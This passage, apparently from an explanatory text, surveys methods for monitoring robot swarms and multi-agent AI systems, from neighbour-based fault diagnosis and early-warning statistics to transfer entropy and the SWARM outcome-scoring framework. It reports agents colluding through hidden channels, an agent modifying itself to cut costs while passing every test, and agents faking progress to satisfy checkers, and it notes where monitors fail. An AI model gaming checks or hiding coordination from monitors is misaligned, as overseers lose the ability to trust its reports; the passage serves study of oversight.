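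Another method compares what a robot reports about itself with what a neighbour sees. In *Adaptive Online Fault Diagnosis in Autonomous Robot Swarms* (O'Keeffe, Tarapore and colleagues, 2018), each robot describes its own behaviour by six yes-or-no features, and a neighbour estimates the same features by observing it. If a robot registers its motors as running but its neighbour sees it standing still, the robot has a problem, whatever the rest of the swarm is doing. The neighbour declares a fault if the two descriptions disagree in at least 88% of 29 successive checks.

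### From detection to repair

To repair a faulty robot, an operator needs to know what is wrong with it. In the scheme by O'Keeffe and colleagues, the neighbouring robot that detected the fault drives up to the faulty one and tests it. It checks, in order, whether the faulty robot responds to messages, has power, can sense its neighbour, and can turn on each wheel and drive straight. The power check comes before the motor test because a robot without power would fail both.

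*Immune-Inspired Fault Diagnosis for Robot Swarms* (O'Keeffe, 2019) describes a swarm that stores the pattern of behaviour that went with a fault after repairing it successfully. When the swarm detects a similar pattern, it tries the same diagnosis first. In hour-long simulations, ten robots diagnosed 68% of faults from memory, and 93% when they used a memory that another swarm had built up. Detection took about 44 seconds. O'Keeffe also tested the diagnosis system on real robots, but the repairs, such as replacing a motor, happened only in simulation.

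The 2025 detector can make some diagnoses without a separate test by finding the stored fault that a robot's behaviour most resembles. In 87% of the cases with a real fault, it correctly identified whether the left motor, the right motor or both were worn.

Early detection may also let a robot return for repair before it breaks down. In O'Keeffe's simulations of wear, the best time to recall a robot was when its parts had fallen to about 75% of full condition. At 30%, some robots could no longer get back. In a single-robot test, the detector typically flagged motor wear at 57% when it had stored examples to draw on, which is later than ideal but early enough for most robots to return. Swarms that used the detector collected 70 to 97% as much as those whose robots were recalled at the best time.

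In his study of predictive repair, O'Keeffe compared recalling worn robots with shutting them down where they stood and sending replacements. When the detector set the timing, ten robots in an open arena collected more than twice as much with recall as with shutdown. But the detector acts while a robot can still do useful work, which shutdown wastes. When shutdown was timed as well as possible, the robots collected 3% less with recall than with shutdown. Recall had a more convincing advantage in narrow corridors, where 20 robots collected 20% more than with well-timed shutdown.

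### One number for the whole group

An order parameter can reveal a change in the group even when no single member looks unusual. The simplest monitor records the parameter and raises an alarm when it leaves its normal range. The flock may already have broken up by then, so researchers have looked for signs that a group is about to change.

One such sign is slow recovery. Scheffer and colleagues (2009), in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, reviewed evidence from ecosystems, the climate and other systems that many of them recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. A simple equation shows why their fluctuations also grow:

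Next deviation = a × current deviation + random push

After each step, the order parameter keeps a fraction a (between 0 and 1) of its deviation from its usual value. If the random pushes have variance s², the variance of the order parameter settles at s²/(1 − a²).

| Share remaining after one step (a) | Steps for a disturbance to halve | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 s² |
| 0.8 | 3 | 2.8 s² |
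| 0.95 | 14 | 10.3 s² |

The random pushes are the same size in every row. The variance rises because the effect of each push lasts longer and adds to the effects of later ones. Successive readings also become more alike, and in this equation the correlation between them equals a.

Suppose an operator takes eight readings of V, the agreement between a flock's headings, in the morning and eight more in the afternoon:

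- Morning: 0.90, 0.92, 0.90, 0.88, 0.90, 0.92, 0.90, 0.88
- Afternoon: 0.90, 0.94, 0.96, 0.94, 0.90, 0.86, 0.84, 0.86

Both series average 0.90, so a display of the average would show no change. The variance is 0.0002 in the morning and 0.0017 in the afternoon, more than eight times as high.

One finds the correlation between successive readings by multiplying each deviation from the average by the next one, adding up the products and dividing by the sum of the squared deviations. In the morning, every product is zero because alternate readings are exactly average. In the afternoon, the products add up to 0.0096 and the squares to 0.0136, which gives a correlation of 0.71. When the flock drifts from its usual state, it now takes several readings to return.

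A correlation of 0.35 from eight readings would justify a closer look, but not much confidence, because eight unrelated readings could easily give a correlation that strong in either direction by chance. An operator would need many more readings to be confident, and collecting them takes time.

### False alarms and missed changes

Variance also rises when the random pushes get bigger, so gusty wind or noisy sensors would make V fluctuate more even if the flock were in no danger of breaking up. A slow outside influence, such as a gradual change in the light, can make successive readings more alike. Looking for both signs together helps, because stronger random pushes alone raise the variance but not the correlation between successive readings.

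Past records can make early warning signals look more reliable than they are. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy*, simulated systems that changed state by chance, without getting closer to a tipping point. When they selected only the runs that ended in a change, the usual statistics gave more false alarms than expected. A researcher who studies only swarms that collapsed could overestimate the signals in the same way.

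A fast attack may also give no warning, because it leaves no time to take the series of readings that would show recovery slowing down. Yllanes and colleagues, for example, switched off alignment in part of their flock all at once. They found the larger fluctuations in flocks with fixed shares of dissenters, so their results do not show whether a monitor could give useful warning as the share rose.

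A group with two stable states is also hard to monitor in this way, because a large enough push can move it from one state to the other even while it still recovers quickly from small disturbances. This could happen in groups like those in the opinion experiments. In such cases, an operator would learn more from a forecast based on normal behaviour, like that of Magistrali and Shani.

The operator also has to choose the right number to watch, as the steered flocks and the conflicting measures of ant clustering showed.

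### Following influence through a group

A change in an order parameter does not identify who started it. Transfer entropy can give some indication. Schreiber (2000) introduced it in *Measuring Information Transfer*. It measures how much one agent's past helps to predict another agent's next move, beyond what the second agent's own past already reveals. In its simplest form, the transfer entropy from agent Y to agent X is:

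T(Y→X) = Σ p(x′, x, y) log₂ [p(x′ | x, y) / p(x′ | x)]

Here x and y are the current states of X and Y, and x′ is the next state of X. The fraction compares two predictions of x′, one that uses both agents and one that uses only X. The sum averages the logarithm over all combinations of states, weighted by how often each combination occurs. The result is in bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss.

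For example, suppose robot Y turns left or right at random at every step, and robot X tends to repeat the turn that Y has just made:

| How often X repeats Y's last turn | T(Y→X) in bits |
|---|---|
| 50% (no influence) | 0 |
| 75% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 100% | 1 |

The transfer entropy from X to Y is zero in every row, so the measure shows which robot influences the other. Comparing the robots' turns at the same moment would not detect the copying, because the turns match only half the time even when X copies Y perfectly.

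The logarithm can also be calculated for a single moment instead of averaged. Wang, Miller and colleagues (2012) used this local version in *Quantifying and Tracing Information Cascades in Swarms* to track how changes passed from neighbour to neighbour in simulated swarms. They found that information travelled in waves, as researchers had long suspected. A local value is negative when the neighbour's movement makes the prediction worse. Negative values let them distinguish waves of conflicting information from waves of coordinated motion. The strongest transfer tended to come after the stage at which the swarm's past was most informative about its future.

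This could help an operator trace a disturbance back towards its source. However, transfer entropy measures prediction, not cause. If an obstacle makes robot Y turn and, a moment later, robot X, Y will seem to influence X even if they cannot detect each other. The same problem would affect a study of why so many agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Transfer entropy can also miss the altered agents that matter most. A stubborn robot that always broadcasts "blue" has only one state, so knowing that state never helps predict what other robots will do. Its transfer entropy is zero, however many robots it causes to switch to blue. An analyst who thought to record whether each robot heard the stubborn one at a given step could avoid this problem.

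The amount of data needed grows quickly with the number of options and the length of history considered. With two possible turns and one step of history, there are eight combinations to count. With ten options and five steps of history, there are 100 billion. A group of 1,000 agents also has 999,000 directed pairs, so some will appear to show strong influence by chance. Analysts usually simplify the states before they start, then shuffle the data to see how large a value can arise by chance.

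Collective behaviour is harder to monitor in language-model agents because their messages can contain almost anything. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) avoided this problem by using a guessing game in which agents could not communicate and received only minimal feedback as a group. The test measured how well the agents' past behaviour predicted the group's future behaviour. It then separated the predictive information from individual agents from the information that appeared only when agents were considered together, which is a possible sign of coordination.

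Agents with plain instructions showed joint patterns over time but little coordination towards the goal. Giving each agent a persona made their roles differ more consistently. When the instructions also told them to think about what the others might do, their contributions began to complement one another. Groups that could not have coordinated did not produce the same results. Coordination can therefore arise without messages, so reading messages would not always reveal it. The test does not show whether the coordination is harmful.

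Other tests look for secret cooperation. Aiersilan and Savitt (2026), in *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, describe *Audit the Whisper* (Tailor, 2025), which uses information theory to look for hidden channels between agents and limits the rate of false alarms. They suggest monitoring the whole population with continuous measures as an early warning and saving heavier audits of agents' actions for suspicious cases.

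### Scoring the results

An operator may care more about whether a group's work is causing harm than about how the group behaves. Aiersilan and Savitt built a simulation framework called SWARM (System-Wide Assessment of Risk in Multi-agent systems) to measure this. It simulates groups of agents that propose deals or tasks to one another, and estimates the probability that each interaction was beneficial rather than labelling it safe or unsafe.

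The estimate starts from a score between −1 and 1:

Score = 0.4 × progress + 0.2 × rework + 0.2 × checks + 0.2 × engagement

Progress measures how far the task advanced. The rework value falls each time someone has to redo the task, and the checks value falls when a checker rejects the result or flags a misused tool. Engagement measures whether the other party became more or less involved. The probability of benefit is then:

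p = 1 / (1 + e^(−2 × score))

Suppose a task makes good progress (0.8), needs one round of rework (−0.4), fails one check (0.4) and leaves engagement unchanged (0). The score is 0.32 − 0.08 + 0.08 + 0 = 0.32, and p is about 0.65. A pass-or-fail system would probably accept the result without recording the remaining 35% risk.

Two measures describe the whole group. "Toxicity" here means the average of 1 − p over accepted interactions. The quality gap is the average p of accepted interactions minus the average p of rejected ones. A negative gap means the group tends to accept worse offers than it rejects.

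If a group accepts interactions with p of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 and rejects one with 0.4, its toxicity and quality gap are both 0.3. If the three accepted values then all fall to 0.55, they still pass a test with a threshold of 0.5, but toxicity rises to 0.45. Aiersilan and Savitt report a related case in which an agent repeatedly changed itself to cut costs. It still passed every pass-or-fail test, but the continuous measures could detect the decline in quality.

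They simulated seven groups of five to ten agents, some honest and others opportunistic, deceptive or hostile, and varied the rules for controlling them. The results were mostly a warning about overreacting:

- Strict rules reduced the group's total benefit by more than 40% without making it safer.
- Charging agents for the full expected harm of their interactions turned a total benefit of 262 into a loss of 67, and toxicity stayed the same.
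- Temporarily freezing agents with high toxicity worked best at a moderate threshold. A very strict one removed too much useful activity.

The second result occurred because the agents followed fixed scripts, so a charge could reduce their payoffs but could not improve their behaviour. Aiersilan and Savitt report that charges reduced toxicity and increased total benefit in related experiments where the system could adapt which interactions it accepted. The strict group also had more bad agents than the baseline group and different payoffs, so comparing them directly cannot show how much of the loss the rules caused.

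Even a perfect score of 1 gives a p of only 0.88, so toxicity cannot fall below 0.12. An agent that scored 0.6 on every interaction would have a toxicity of 0.23, enough to get it frozen at the strictest threshold tested, 0.20. An operator therefore has to set the threshold by observing normal activity, rather than by judging whether a percentage seems high.

Aiersilan and Savitt also applied the framework, without redesigning it, to agents running on Claude and GPT-4o mini. However, the scores depend on the quality of the signals used to compute them. Agents that learned to fake progress or satisfy the checker would look safe, and harm to outsiders would count only if a signal reflected it.

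### Choosing a monitor and responding to an alarm

The methods differ in what they require and how quickly they can respond:

| What the monitor observes | Data needed | Delay | Common cause of false alarms | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual neighbours | Movements of nearby robots | About a minute in simulation | Healthy robots in unusual situations, or a mostly faulty swarm | The robots themselves |
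| Departure from a prediction | The robot's program and exact position | About ten seconds, plus smoothing | Errors in the simulation | An operator with tracking equipment |
| State of the group | A long series of one measurement | Many readings | More noise or changing surroundings | Anyone who can see the whole group |
| Flow of influence | Detailed histories of many agents | Usually long, often after the event | Shared causes and chance patterns | An analyst with full records |
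| Results | Outcomes and quality checks | Until results arrive | Poor signals or a strict threshold | Whoever runs the tasks or marketplace |

Comparing robots with their neighbours suits a swarm that its operator cannot see, because the method needs no central observer. A company that keeps complete records of software agents could run most of these methods on them, but an outside investigator usually needs the company to grant access first. Some swarms allow simpler checks on specific behaviour, such as Luna and Lu's test of whether trail-following robots return on time.

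An alarm about an individual robot is the easiest to act on. The operator can recall the robot, test it, switch it off or ignore its messages. If the alarm is false, the swarm loses the work of one healthy member.

A warning about the whole group does not identify any member to remove, but the operator can pause the task, return to an earlier version of the software or reduce contact between members while looking for the cause. Adding corrective agents is riskier, because too few can make the problem worse, as happened in the ant simulations.

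Evidence about influence between members can help an operator decide which connection to cut. Other members may be sending the same message, so the operator has to check whether the behaviour stops after the connection is cut. When an outcome score gets worse, the operator can inspect recent results before releasing them.

Monitoring does not prevent harm if the people who investigate an alarm let the harmful task continue, as they did after OpenAI's alert in June 2026.
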